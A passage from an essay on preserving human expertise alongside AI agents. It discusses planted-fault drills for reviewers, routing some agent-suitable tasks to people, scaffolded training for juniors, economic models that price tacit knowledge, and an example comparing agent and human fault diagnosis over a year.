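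Counting false alarms discourages indiscriminate flagging, and having team members take turns planting faults makes the faults less predictable. A better safeguard is to compare test scores with the rate of real faults. If scores rise from 60% to 80% but the finance department still finds as many errors per thousand invoices as before, people may only have got better at the test.

The World Economic Forum article proposes that rules on human oversight should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, not just be present. This is sensible, but any such requirement encourages people to train for the test. For a small team, a standard for each area of work is probably safer than one for each person. The team could require, for example, that at least two people can diagnose most of the faults planted in payments. This matches what the team needs and gives people a reason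 to teach one another.

### Giving people work that an agent could do

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the software that assigns work should perhaps occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise have given to an agent, purely to maintain their skills. They also suggest asking experts to explain each judgement or to do a pre-mortem, in which they describe how the decision might fail.

For junior staff, they propose software that tracks what each person can do and picks tasks slightly beyond that. An agent would supply a template or a partial solution at first, then gradually give less help. They prefer this to having juniors watch agents work. Lave and Wenger's tailors trained their apprentices in a similar way, but here software would have to judge when someone was ready for the next step.

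Tomašev and colleagues have proposed this but haven't tested it. Economists are exploring similar ideas. Gan and Gan cite a model by Singh and colleagues in which a firm accepts lower output now to keep workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill they will need when the AI fails. They also cite a protocol by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues that puts a price on losing tacit knowledge when a company decides whether to automate a role. The protocol can therefore recommend keeping a role that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor automating.

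A small team can try a simple version. The monthly plan for four people already includes eight faults that they diagnose without AI. Software could pick these at random, after excluding anything urgent or irreversible, because people who choose their own practice may stick to faults they already understand. The random choice could be weighted towards areas in which only one person is competent. This will occasionally delay a repair, so the team should decide beforehand how long a delay is acceptable.

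An agent can work on a copy of each fault at the same time as a person, which gives the team a fair comparison. After a year, both will have tried to diagnose the same 96 faults. Suppose the agent gets 90 right and the people get 60. The people could still be valuable, depending on how they did on the six that the agent got wrong. If they solved five of those, their practice is useful even when the agent is available. If they solved none, the team has some evidence, though only from six cases, that it needs their skill mainly for when the agent is unavailable.
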